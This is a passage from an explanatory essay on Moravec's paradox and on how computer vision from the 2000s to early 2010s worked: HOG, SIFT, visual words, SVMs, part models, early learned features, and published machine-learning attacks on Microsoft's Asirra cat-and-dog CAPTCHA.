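It is less clear what evolution supplies. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote of a billion years of experience encoded in the brain's sensory and motor regions, which suggests that a baby inherits something like a finished vision program. *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an Epoch AI essay (Erdil, 2024), argues that this can't be right because the genome is too small to contain the strengths of the brain's connections. The human genome has about three billion letters, while the Los Alamos team estimates that the visual cortex alone has about 10¹⁴ connections, or more than 30,000 for each letter. According to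 the essay, evolution designed the network and the way it learns, and each person then trains it during their lifetime.

The paradox is less discouraging for engineers if evolution supplied mostly a good way to learn, rather than a finished vision program stored in the genome. They then need a good way for machines to learn, enough examples and enough computing power. That is still difficult, but much easier than reproducing the results of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error.

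### What people can't observe in themselves

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, explained the difficulty more in terms of programming than evolution. In the late 1960s, he and Seymour Papert set out to build a robot at MIT that could play with children's blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky recalls that the robot needed hundreds of small programs. Some found the edges of blocks through a television camera, some recognized the robot's hand, and others used touch to check whether a block was where it appeared to be. The team even had to deal with the possibility that the robot would take a block out of the tower it was building to put it on top.

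Such everyday problems turned out to be more complicated than many puzzles that adults consider hard. Minsky's explanation was that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". People notice their thinking mostly when it goes badly. A skill that works flawlessly runs without attention, so it feels simple, however much machinery it requires. Minsky concluded that people can't trust their offhand judgments about which of their abilities are simple. He had already suggested in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) that people know no more, and maybe less, about how they think of ordinary things than about how they get creative ideas.

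People can recognize a cat without being able to say exactly how, which fits the failure of written rules very well. A person looking at a photograph of a cat knows at once what it is, and mentions pointed ears when asked why. But the ears can't be the whole reason, because the same person recognizes the cat with its ears flattened. Psychologists had to run experiments to learn that infants rely mainly on the head, because adults could not have discovered this by introspection.

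Minsky's point explains why programmers couldn't write down their own method of seeing, but that matters only if they are trying to copy it. Chess masters can't fully explain how they judge a position either, and computers beat them anyway by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The point also doesn't apply to a program that learns from examples, because a person can label a photograph "cat" without knowing how they recognized it.

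### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Many people treat Moravec's paradox as an established fact. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) does so when explaining why people are bad at chess. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, used the paradox, without testing whether it is true, to help score 19,000 work tasks by how open they are to automation. Schaal assumed that skills that evolved late vary more from person to person, and took that variation as one sign that a task would be easy for AI.

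In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay for the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that nobody had ever tested the paradox, which he took in its popular form: what is hard for people is easy for AI, and the reverse. To test it, one would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot the results, but it is hard to decide which tasks to include.

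Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe. Programmers deal with thousands of these every day without remark. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, picking hit songs, or reading undeciphered ancient scripts. Narayanan also includes in this group the thousands of problems that computer scientists have proved to be NP-complete, which gives strong mathematical reasons to doubt that any fast general method exists for them. Serious researchers mostly avoid such tasks or work on easier versions.

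The remaining tasks are the ones researchers find interesting. Playing soccer is a good test of progress because machines find it hard, while people do it easily and so show that it is possible. Web search makes a useful product because machines can easily do what would be hard for people. Anyone who looks only at tasks like these will see a strong negative relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, because they have left out the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both.

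This effect can be strong. For example, in a set of 100 tasks with 25 in each of the four groups, knowing whether a task is easy for people does not help predict whether it is easy for machines, so the correlation is zero. Removing the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both changes the correlation to −1, the most negative value possible, although the remaining tasks are the same. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what AI researchers consider worth working on and cannot predict what will be easy or hard next.

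Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which worked out how to stack blocks by manipulating symbols. Such programs succeeded in narrow domains with complete rules, like chess, and failed elsewhere. Reasoning about the real world takes common-sense knowledge, which believers in the paradox list among the things that are hard for machines. If so, reasoning in general was never easy for machines. Narayanan suspects that reasoning builds on the older abilities of animal brains and may not exist as a separate skill.

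The paradox may mislead people into expecting superhuman reasoning soon, because reasoning is supposedly the easy part, and into feeling reassured that robots will improve only slowly. Narayanan would rather societies prepare for technologies that already exist, since even breakthroughs take a long time to spread.

The sampling argument weakens the evidence for the popular version but doesn't disprove that version. Without a fair sample of tasks, nobody can show that the true correlation is zero, either.

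Erdil's version of the paradox is more modest, and the objection weakens it less. Erdil claims only that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI. In Erdil's example, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, made much the same objection as Narayanan, and the replies to it apply to both objections. One commenter answered that the original paradox, which was about perception, still held because computer vision had not caught up with people's instant understanding of a scene. Another questioned whether difficulty is a single scale. On this view, each ability has its own enormous range, and people occupy a narrow band of it, high for recognizing objects and very low for manipulating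 symbols. Within one ability, tasks could rank in almost the same order of difficulty for people and machines, and most would still be trivial for one and impossible for the other.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) provides a partial test of the paradox, using tasks that people do on computers. It measures difficulty for people by the estimated time a person would need, and difficulty for machines by the average score of five AI models. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the models, compared with 44.4% of those that would take less than half an hour. This is the opposite of the pattern described by the popular paradox. But only 11.1% of the quick tasks were easy for the models, and the paper attributes this to the demands of perceiving and interacting with the screen, which is closer to what Moravec originally said. The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary,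 and computer tasks are hardly a fair sample of everything people do.

The objection undermines any inference that a task easy for a child and hard for a machine will stay hard for machines for a long time. Narayanan's example is computer vision, which people stopped citing as a case of the paradox after object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. Narayanan notes that most of the scientific ideas behind that improvement predate *Mind Children*. The objection does not affect the explanation of why cats and dogs were hard to tell apart, because tangled images and the failure on cars and planes are findings about vision and would stand even if no other ability followed the same pattern.

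## What were hand-designed features, and how did they work?

Somebody looked at the two pixels and thought of the feature |x₁ − x₂|, which separates a striped cat from a plain dog. Computer vision in the 2000s worked in much the same way on a larger scale. Researchers chose fixed formulas for the features, and the machine learned only the last step, from the features to the answer.

Yann LeCun of New York University had long argued that machines should learn the features as well as the classifier. His lecture slides *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (2009) described the standard recipe as fixed features plus a "shallow" classifier. In slides for another lecture that year, *Learning Hierarchies of Invariant Visual Features*, he wrote that machine learning's big success had been learning classifiers from labeled data, on the assumption that people had already "intelligently designed"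 the way the data is represented.

### Counting edge directions

Most of these designs start from edges. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs described one of the simplest, usually called HOG, in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005). A gradient measures how steeply brightness changes at a pixel and in which direction. The program calculates gₓ by subtracting the brightness of the pixel on the left from that of the pixel on the right, and gᵧ by subtracting the brightness of the pixel above from that of the pixel below. The strength of the gradient is √(gₓ² + gᵧ²), and gₓ and gᵧ also determine its direction.

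The 4-by-4-pixel patch on the left below shows the corner of a light shape (brightness 120) on a dark background (40). On the right, the shape has moved one pixel up and one pixel to the left.

```
40   40   40   40          40   40   40   40
40   40   40   40          40  120  120  120
40   40  120  120          40  120  120  120
40   40  120  120          40  120  120  120
```

Only the four middle pixels have neighbors on every side within the patch. In the left-hand patch, the upper left middle pixel has four equally bright neighbors, so its gradient is zero. At the upper right one, the pixel below is 80 brighter than the pixel above, so the gradient is 80, pointing down. The lower left one has a gradient of 80 pointing right. At the lower right one, both differences are 80, so the gradient's strength is √(80² + 80²), or about 113, and its direction is diagonal.

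The program then adds up the strengths in each of eight directions. It gets 80 for right, 113 for diagonally down and right, 80 for down, and zero for the other five. It divides each total by the length of the vector they form, √(80² + 113² + 80²) = 160, which gives 0.50, 0.71 and 0.50 for the three nonzero directions.

This histogram stays the same under several changes that cause errors in a program comparing pixels. If someone dims the lamp by half, every gradient halves, but so does the length, so the three numbers stay the same. Adding a constant brightness to every pixel doesn't change any of the differences. The shift doesn't change the histogram either. Five of the 16 pixels in the right-hand patch differ by 80 from those on the left, but the same three gradients occur at different pixels. If the shape moves one more pixel in the same direction, though, it fills the whole patch and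 the histogram is empty. The histogram tolerates shifts only up to about the size of the region over which the program counts.

Real HOG uses bigger regions. Dalal and Triggs's pedestrian detector divided a window of 64 by 128 pixels into cells of 8 by 8 and sorted the gradients in each cell into nine directions. It treated opposite directions as the same, so a dark coat against a light wall counted like a light coat against a dark one. It then rescaled the cells in overlapping blocks of two by two to even out the contrast. The window has 105 such blocks, each with four cells of nine numbers, which makes 3,780 features.

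Dalal and Triggs tested each stage of HOG and found that it worked better when it recorded the direction of an edge precisely and its position fairly roughly. HOG separated people from background almost perfectly on an existing set of pedestrian photographs, so they put together a harder set with more than 1,800 labeled images of people.

Recording position only roughly works well for pedestrians because the heads, shoulders and legs of people standing or walking are in roughly the same places. A foot that is a few pixels off usually stays in its cell. When a cat curls up, its edges move across many cells and point in new directions, so the 3,780 numbers have little in common with those for the same cat standing. Even tilting its head by 20 degrees moves every edge of the head into the next direction, because the nine directions are spread over a half-circle, 20 degrees apart.

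### Patches that keep their description

SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, handles tilting better. David Lowe of the University of British Columbia introduced it in 1999 and published the full version in 2004. Its original purpose was to find the same spot on the same object in two different photographs, and it works in four steps:

1. The program blurs the image by varying amounts and looks for spots that stand out from their surroundings. The amount of blur at which a spot stands out most indicates its size. The program drops spots that are faint or that lie along a straight edge, where the exact position is uncertain. In one of Lowe's examples, an image of 233 by 189 pixels, 536 of 832 candidates survived.
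2. Around each spot, the program makes a histogram of gradients in 36 directions. It takes the strongest direction as a reference and measures all the others from it. If the picture rotates, the reference rotates too.
3. It divides the patch around the spot into a grid of four by four squares and counts gradients in eight directions in each square. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.
4. It scales the 128 numbers to a total length of 1, cuts any number above 0.2 down to 0.2, and scales them again. The cut keeps a few very strong edges, such as those caused by glare, from dominating the description.

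The patch is 16 samples wide, so each square covers four by four samples, and a gradient can move by up to four samples and still contribute to the same histogram. Lowe took this idea from neuroscience. Some neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to an edge at a certain angle anywhere within a small region. In 1997, Edelman, Intrator and Poggio imitated these neurons in experiments with computer models of objects and animals. When an object was turned by 20 degrees, comparing gradients at exactly the same positions identified it 35% of the time. Allowing the gradients to shift raised this to 94%.

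SIFT therefore tolerates changes in size, rotation, lighting and, to a degree, viewpoint. It can match the white patch on a particular cat's chest across two photographs. But another cat's chest has different markings, and nothing in SIFT makes the two descriptions similar, so telling cats from dogs requires a looser kind of match.

### Visual words

One solution came from programs that sort documents by topic. These programs can ignore grammar and word order and count how often each word occurs, because an article that contains "goal" and "referee" several times is probably about sport. In 2004, *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, by Csurka, Dance and colleagues, applied the same method to image patches. Most people now call the result a bag of visual words.

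The program has to make its own list of words, because images don't come with one. Csurka and colleagues computed SIFT descriptions for about 640,000 patches from 1,776 photographs and grouped similar descriptions using k-means, a standard procedure. It starts with k arbitrary centers, assigns every description to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of the descriptions assigned to it, and repeats until nothing changes.

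The procedure is easiest to follow if each description is a single number instead of SIFT's 128. Suppose the descriptions are 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the two centers start at 1 and 2. Only the 1 is closest to the first center, so that center stays put, while the second moves to 7, the average of the other three. Now the 2 is closer to the first center, so the groups become {1, 2} and {9, 10}, the centers move to 1.5 and 9.5, and the procedure stops.

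Csurka and colleagues tried various numbers of centers and settled on 1,000. Each center is a "word", meaning a kind of patch that occurs often. A word need not correspond to anything a person would name, such as an eye or a wheel. A photograph becomes a list of 1,000 counts, one for each word.

The photographs showed faces, buildings, trees, cars, phones, bikes and books. Based on the published results, a very simple classifier labeled about 72% of them correctly. A program that always answered "face" would have scored 45%, because 792 of the photographs were faces. Buildings were hardest. The classifier labeled 44% of them correctly and mistook 19% for books.

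A bag of words records how often each feature appears in an image but not where, which is why Zhang (2007) describes such methods as orderless. Ignoring position can help with a curled-up cat, because an ear still counts as an ear when it lies next to the tail. But the program also counts patches of the sofa, without separating them from patches of the cat. Cats and dogs also both have fur, eyes, noses and paws, and much of the difference between them lies in the shape and arrangement of these parts, which a bag of words discards.

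Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce, in *Beyond Bags of Features* (2006), kept some information about where patches were in the image. They computed SIFT descriptions every 8 pixels across the whole image instead of only at spots that stand out. For a picture of 300 by 300 pixels, this gives about 1,300 patches and 166,000 numbers, more than the picture's 90,000 pixels. They sorted the patches into 200 words, then counted the words in the whole image, in each quarter, and in each square of a four-by-four grid. These 21 regions give 21 × 200 = 4,200 counts.

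To compare two photographs, the program takes the smaller of the two counts for each word in each region and adds these up, giving less weight to matches found only across the whole image than to matches within a small square. Suppose two photographs each contain the same word twice. In the first photograph, both occurrences are in the upper left quarter, while in the second, one is in the upper left and the other is in the lower right. There are two matches across the whole image, but only one within the same quarter. If a match found only across the whole image counts half as much as one within a quarter, the score is 1 + ½ = 1.5, whereas two identical layouts would score 2.

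On Caltech101, where the crude V1 model had done so well, the grid raised accuracy from 41.2% to 64.6%, with 30 training photographs per category. Those photographs were carefully framed, which suits a grid. On another set, which showed bicycles and people at many sizes and in many poses, the gain was only about three or four percentage points. Lazebnik and colleagues wrote that they had not designed the method to cope with clutter or changes of pose.

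The results for individual categories also suggest that the method would have trouble with pets. It recognized 97.6% of minarets, helped by corner artifacts from rotating the pictures, and 94.6% of Windsor chairs. It recognized only 27.6% of cougars and 27.5% of beavers. Lazebnik and colleagues blamed the animals' lack of texture, which leaves few distinctive patches to count.

### The step the machine learned

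Whatever the features were, the last step was usually a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM places the boundary between classes to make the margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest training example, as wide as possible. Suppose two cats have values of 2 and 3 on a single feature, and two dogs have values of 7 and 9. Any cutoff between 3 and 7 sorts all four correctly. The SVM sets the cutoff at 5, which leaves a margin of 2 on each side. Only the examples at 3 and 7 determine this cutoff, and they are the "support vectors" that give the method its name.

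When no boundary separates the training examples perfectly, an SVM can still be trained by allowing some errors and penalizing each one. The farther an example is on the wrong side of the boundary, the larger the penalty. The user has to choose how heavily to penalize errors overall. For more than two classes, researchers typically trained one SVM per class to separate that class from all the others, then picked the class with the highest score.

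An SVM can also draw curved boundaries, by means of a formula called a kernel that measures how similar two examples are. One simple kernel for two pixels multiplies the matching values of two pictures u and v, adds the products and squares the result:

K(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)² = u₁²v₁² + 2u₁u₂v₁v₂ + u₂²v₂².

Using this kernel has the same effect as replacing each picture with the three numbers x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂² before looking for a flat boundary. Weighting those numbers by 1, −√2 and 1 and adding them gives (x₁ − x₂)², which is 6,400 for both pictures of the striped cat and 0 for the plain dog. An SVM with the right kernel can therefore solve the two-pixel problem from raw brightness, without a hand-designed feature.

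This doesn't carry over to photographs, and the SVM's formula helps to explain why. With a kernel, its score for a new picture x is

score = α₁y₁K(x₁, x) + α₂y₂K(x₂, x) + … + b,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are now whole training pictures, y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the α's are weights found in training. In other words, the SVM compares the new picture with stored examples and takes a weighted vote. If K compares pictures pixel by pixel, the vote suffers from the old problem that a cat no longer resembles itself after moving five pixels to the left. An SVM needs a good description of the input and a good measure of similarity, as LeCun pointed out, and it was up to people to supply both.

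### Templates with movable parts

The deformable part model was the most elaborate of the common designs, and the only one that tried to deal directly with bodies that change shape. In 2008, Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan, in *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model*, described an object by one coarse HOG template for the whole and several finer templates for its parts. Each part has an expected position but may move away from it at a cost. The score for a given spot in the image is

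score = m₀ + (m₁ − c₁) + (m₂ − c₂) + … + (mₙ − cₙ) + b,

where m₀ says how well the overall template matches, each other m says how well a part matches, and each c is the cost of moving that part. If a part lies dx cells to the side of its expected position and dy cells above or below it, the cost is

c = a₁dx + a₂dy + a₃dx² + a₄dy²,

with a's that the program learns separately for each part. The program tries every position for every part, keeps the best, and slides the whole arrangement across the image at many sizes.

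Suppose the template for an ear scores 0.2 at the expected position and 0.9 two cells to the left, and the penalty for moving a part is 0.1 times the square of the distance. Moving the ear gives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is better than 0.2, so the program moves it. If the cat has tucked its head under its tail and the ear is ten cells away, the penalty would be 10, far more than any match could score, so the program leaves the part where it is and keeps the score of 0.2. Most of the other parts have the same problem, and the overall template no longer fits either, so the program misses the cat.

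Researchers could partly get around this by training a mixture of several models for one category. *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, a 2010 paper by Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, used this method. It works well for bicycles, which look very different from the side and from the front but have few other distinct views, but cats take too many poses for a few models to cover. A cat's head keeps its shape even when its body curls up, and later systems built for cats and dogs relied on that.

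People drew a box around each object in the training images but did not mark its parts, so the program had to learn what the parts should be and where they were. It repeatedly used its current templates to find the best position for each part, then retrained the templates, much like an ordinary SVM, as if those positions were correct. *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, a 2013 overview by Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, credits the use of hidden variables, here the part positions, with making it possible to detect objects that vary greatly in appearance.

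The test for such detectors was the PASCAL challenge, a yearly competition to find objects of up to 20 kinds, including cats and dogs, in ordinary photographs. One year's collection had about 10,000 images with 25,000 labeled objects, according to a talk by Felzenszwalb. At finding people, the 2008 model doubled the 2006 contest's best average precision (a score for how well a detector ranks and locates true instances). It also beat the best 2007 results in ten of the 20 categories. Unlike many of the gains on Caltech101, this was a real advance on difficult photographs.

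### How much people had put in

Researchers built a lot of knowledge about images into these tools: edges matter more than absolute brightness, lighting tends to change a whole patch at once, nearby positions are roughly interchangeable, and parts of an object stay roughly in place. None of the tools contains a rule about whiskers or muzzles, and the same HOG formula works for pedestrians, bicycles and pets.

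Designers also chose many specific numbers. In SIFT, a person set how much to blur the image at the start, how faint a spot could be, how many squares and directions to use, and a cap of 0.2 on large values. Lowe chose these settings largely by trying different values and measuring how many patches still matched. Beyond a grid of four by four squares with eight directions, extra detail could make matching worse, because the description became more sensitive to small distortions. This was a sort of training, except that a person adjusted the settings one at a time, over years.

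The systems differed in how much they learned. The HOG detector learned one weight for each of its 3,780 features, and these weights captured which edges in which places suggest a person. The bag of words also learned its vocabulary, without labels. The part model learned templates, positions and penalties for parts being out of place. But all of them could learn only from the output of the fixed formulas. If a cat differed from a small dog in a subtle curve of the muzzle that eight or nine directions per cell blurred away, no amount of training on those features could recover it.

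Several groups were trying to have machines learn the features, but for years they had little success on the standard tests of object recognition, so it was not simply out of stubbornness that other researchers kept designing features by hand.

### Why learned features had not yet won

In slides from July 2009, under the heading "OUCH!", LeCun compared two systems on Caltech101 with 30 training photographs per category. A convolutional network that learned all its features from labeled examples scored 29.0%, while SIFT with the spatial grid and an SVM scored 64.6%.

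The slide's explanation is that the network had too many adjustable numbers for so few examples. There were about 3,060 training photographs, 30 in each of 102 categories, including one for backgrounds. A two-stage network described later in the same slides had roughly 750,000 adjustable numbers, or about 245 per photograph. Such a network can fit its training photographs in a huge number of ways, most of which are useless for new photographs. SIFT avoids this problem because it has no numbers to adjust.

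Learned features already did better than hand-designed ones where labels were plentiful. In his slides *Deep Learning* (2008), LeCun reported an error rate of 0.62% for convolutional networks and 1.40% for SVMs on a standard set of handwritten digits, which has 60,000 training examples for only ten classes. On a collection of photographs of toys, with thousands of training images for each of five classes, the networks had an error rate of 6.0% and SVMs 11.6%. LeCun (2010) noted that companies already used convolutional networks for tasks from reading text to video surveillance, but that the networks needed large amounts of labeled data.

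Between about 2006 and 2010, a lot of effort therefore went into learning features from images without labels, which were easy to get. One popular approach, sparse coding, looks for a set of templates D from which a program can rebuild any patch x using only a few at a time. It minimizes

E = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|),

where the z's say how much of each template to use. The first term is the error in the rebuilt patch. The second, with a weight λ that a person chooses, makes it expensive to use many templates. The z's then serve as features.

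Early results were respectable but not good enough. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition* (Ranzato, Huang and colleagues, 2007) reached 54% accuracy on Caltech101. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009) did better with a different method, which learns a statistical model of images layer by layer. The model was trained on photographs of natural scenes unrelated to the test. The 24 templates in its first layer learned to detect edges, and many of the 100 in its second layer responded to contours, corners and angles.

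With these features, Lee and colleagues' system scored 65.4% on Caltech101, compared with 64.6% for the spatial grid with SIFT and 66.2% for another system with hand-designed features. With only 15 training photographs per category, it scored 57.7%, and the two systems with hand-designed features scored 56.4% and about 59%. These differences are small given how much the results varied between random selections of photographs, so the three systems performed about equally well. Systems that combined many hand-designed features did better than all three.

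The comparison also mixed learning with design. Lee and colleagues passed their learned features to an SVM that used Lazebnik's spatial grid, so people had still designed the later steps. The first layer had learned edge detectors, which researchers had been using for decades, so it could hardly have had a big advantage over SIFT.

Higher layers gave more promising results. When Lee and colleagues trained further layers on unlabeled photographs of faces or cars, the templates came to resemble parts of these objects and then whole objects. They also measured how reliably a single feature could distinguish faces from motorbikes and cars. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score rose from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.95 in the third. None of the hand-designed patch descriptions had anything comparable. But the categories were few and distinct, which made them much easier to tell apart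 than two furry animals.

Also in 2009, a group at NYU (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun) published *What is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, which made it even less clear what learning had contributed. They filled the templates of a two-stage network with random numbers, trained only the final classifier, and got almost 63% on Caltech101. Training the templates as well raised the score to just over 65%. Most of the accuracy evidently came from the hand-designed steps around the templates: ignoring whether a response is positive or negative, evening out the contrast, and averaging over small regions. According to LeCun's slides, ignoring the sign of the responses alone raised a one-stage system's score from 14.5% to 50.0%.

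With these steps, a network could also do much better than the 29.0% had suggested. Two years later, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a network on labeled examples alone and reached 69%, as reported in *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, a paper written in November 2011 but not posted until 2016. The main additions were a penalty that kept most of the network's responses near zero and averaging over regions of several sizes. Their best system, which first learned templates partly from labels and partly by rebuilding patches, scored 70.6%. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledged that the more accurate methods still used SIFT for the first stage and learned the second, so the best approach to this test in 2011 was still a hybrid of hand-designed and learned features.

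Caltech101 was probably a poor test of the benefits of learning. It had too few photographs to learn good features from, and they varied so little that poor features could still score well, as the crude V1 model had shown. The shortage of photographs turned out to be avoidable, because a network can learn its features from one collection and use them on another. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus took a network like the one that had won a much larger contest in 2012, kept the features it had learned from that contest's photographs, and retrained only the final classifier on Caltech101. It easily beat the best previous results.

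## How well did machines of 2006 to 2012 tell cats from dogs?

Most tests of object recognition in the 2000s mixed animals with cars, chairs and airplanes. In 2007 Microsoft Research built one with only cats and dogs. It was meant as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, such as those that open thousands of email accounts to send spam. Most CAPTCHAs of the time showed distorted letters, and programs were getting good at reading them. *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs* (Hernandez-Castro, Ribagorda and Saez, 2009) mentions programs that succeeded about 92% of the time.

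Microsoft's alternative, Asirra, showed a visitor 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked for all the cats. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) reported that people solved it 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. More than 300 people took part in the trials, according to *Four-Dimensional Usability Investigation of Image CAPTCHA* (2016). A description of the photographs on the data-hosting site Hugging Face quotes the Asirra team's story of a tester's four-year-old who kept asking to "play the cat and dog game again". Though only an anecdote, it is a rare case of a small child and a computer being given the same pictures.

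The photographs came from Petfinder, a website that finds homes for animals in shelters. Shelter staff had already labeled more than three million pictures on the site, which added about 10,000 a day, so an attacker could not easily label the whole collection by hand. In return, Microsoft put an "adopt me" link under each picture.

The test was secure only if programs were bad at telling the animals apart. Microsoft's team had tried a classifier that measured how much of each color a photograph contained, and the classifier was right 56.9% of the time. After surveying the literature and consulting vision experts at Microsoft Research, the team concluded that accuracy above 60% would be difficult to reach without a significant advance in the field.

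### From one photograph to twelve

If a program is right about each photograph with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 12 right with probability p¹². A coin toss for each photograph therefore succeeds once in 2¹² = 4,096 attempts. At the accuracy that the experts thought would be difficult to beat, the pass rate is

0.6¹² ≈ 0.0022,

or one attempt in 459. The formula also works in reverse. To pass 99.6% of the time, people have to be right about 99.97% of the photographs, which is one mistake in about 3,000. (That is probably too flattering to people if the reported rate includes any second chances.)

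Barring a major advance in machine vision, Elson and colleagues expected computers to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, far lower than one in 459. This figure can't refer to a single set of 12 photographs, because flipping a coin for each photograph would succeed about 13 times as often. To do that badly, a program would have to label only 40% of the photographs correctly, and reversing all its answers would raise that to 60%.

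The estimate for a single set was evidently 1 in 459, since Philippe Golle's *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (2008) gives the Asirra team's figure for machine-vision attacks as 0.2%, which is the same number rounded. The rest of the promised security most likely came from two extra algorithms that Elson and colleagues proposed for "amplifying the skill gap" between people and computers.

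Such amplification can work, for example, by requiring two correct sets in a row. People's pass rate then falls only from 99.6% to 99.2%, but that of a program with 60% accuracy falls from 1 in 459 to about 1 in 211,000. A somewhat more lenient rule could easily give 1 in 54,000. The 1 in 54,000 figure therefore depended on both the safeguards and the 60% estimate, which was wrong.

A program can score slightly below 60% without looking at the picture, so such a score is poor evidence that it can recognize either animal. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues took 24,998 of Asirra's photographs, half of which showed cats, and examined only statistics of the files. Their simplest program answered "cat" if the file was no larger than 32,137 bytes and "dog" otherwise. It was right 57.8% of the time, slightly more often than Microsoft's classifier, and would have passed one set in 720. With that many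 photographs, luck can't explain the result. Compressed photographs take up more space when they contain more fine detail, so presumably the dog pictures contained more of it, whether in the dogs or in the background.

### Golle's colors and textures

Golle submitted a first version of the attack to a cryptology archive in March 2008, five months after the Asirra team presented their paper. The method had four steps:

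1. Golle collected 13,000 photographs from Asirra's website and sorted them. Cats made up 49.3% and dogs 49.7%. The remaining 1% showed both animals or no recognizable animal.
2. To describe color, the program divided each photograph into a grid of cells, and the range of possible colors into bands of hue, saturation and brightness. For each cell and each color, it recorded a 1 if at least one pixel had that color and a 0 if none did. The finest grid had 25 cells and 360 colors, which gives 25 × 360 = 9,000 ones and zeros. With two coarser grids that distinguished more colors, the total was 15,760.
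3. To describe texture, the program used 5,000 tiles of 5 by 5 pixels, cut from the photographs and chosen so that no two were too similar. For each tile, it found the spot in the photograph that matched best and recorded how far off the match was, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. One SVM learned to separate cats from dogs by color and another by texture. Golle then combined their outputs.

After training on 8,000 photographs, the color SVM correctly classified 77.1% of photographs it had not seen, and the texture SVM 80.4%. Together they reached 82.7%, only slightly better than texture alone, so the two SVMs must have made many of the same mistakes. Even so, the program solved 10.3% of complete Asirra challenges, about 50 times the rate Microsoft's team had expected.

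Surprisingly, recording whether a color was present worked better than recording its amount, as Microsoft's classifier had done. Golle's explanation was that presence doesn't depend on the animal's size. An orange cat sets the same feature to 1 whether it fills a cell or covers only a corner of it, while the amount of orange differs greatly between the two pictures.

The program had learned which colors and small-scale textures were more common in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs. It had learned almost nothing about shape, and nothing in it corresponded to an ear or a muzzle. Scrambling the pixels within each of the 25 cells would leave the color features for that grid unchanged, although nobody could see an animal in the result. The texture features depended on how neighboring pixels fit together, but only within a tile 5 pixels wide, and they didn't record where in the photograph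 the tile matched.

The program also had no information about which pixels belonged to the animal. If shelters photographed dogs on grass more often than cats, for example, it would treat green as evidence of a dog and be more likely to mistake a cat on a lawn for one. Golle trained and tested the program on photographs from the same website, so any such pattern would have raised its score, though it is hard to know by how much. The result on file sizes shows that the collection contained clues unrelated to recognizing animals, but those clues alone gave a score only about eight points above chance, while Golle's program scored almost 33 points above it.

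The 82.7% is also evidence against the experts' view that beating 60% would require a significant advance, since Golle used standard SVMs and fairly simple features. The experts were probably thinking of recognizing the animal, which was very difficult, and underestimated how accurate a program could be using crude statistics.

Even a 10% pass rate is a serious problem for a website, because a program can keep trying. Golle found that one of the Asirra team's two algorithms, which gave partial credit for an almost correct answer, made the problem considerably worse. By the same arithmetic, a program with 82.7% accuracy gets at least 11 of 12 photographs right in about 36% of sets. The other, a "token bucket" that limits attempts, helped, and Golle thought Asirra could still be usable with it.

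### Finding a cat in a scene

Virtually every photograph in Asirra contains a cat or a dog, usually as its main subject, and anyone writing a program to attack it can rely on this. Entrants in the PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge could assume much less. Its photographs often showed several kinds of object, and it had separate tasks for deciding whether a photograph contained, for example, a cat and for drawing a box around each cat.

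VOC scored both tasks by average precision (AP). In the simplest form of AP, the program lists its candidate cats, most confident first. At each real cat on the list, one notes what share of the candidates so far were correct. The AP is the average of these shares over all the real cats in the collection, with a zero for each cat the program missed. Suppose a collection contains four cats and the program lists a cat, a sofa, another cat and a dog, in that order. The shares are 1 and ⅔, and the two missed cats count as zero, so the AP is (1 + ⅔ + 0 + 0) / 4, or 42%. When cats are rare, random guessing gives a much lower AP, so a program that scores 42% is doing much better than chance.

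On the first task in 2007, the best of 17 programs had an AP of 58.8% for cats, while ranking the photographs at random would have given 8.3%. The highest AP for any program on photographs of people was 85.9%. Ranked by best score, cats came tenth of the 20 kinds of object and dogs sixteenth. The organizers also looked at the photographs without cats that five of the leading programs together ranked as most likely to contain one. The top five all showed dogs.

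The programs may have made that mistake partly because people tend to take similar close-ups of cats and dogs, not only because the animals look alike. The photographs most confidently mistaken for bicycles showed birds sitting on branches. A program that counts thin, bar-like patches but largely ignores their arrangement can easily mistake branches for frames and spokes.

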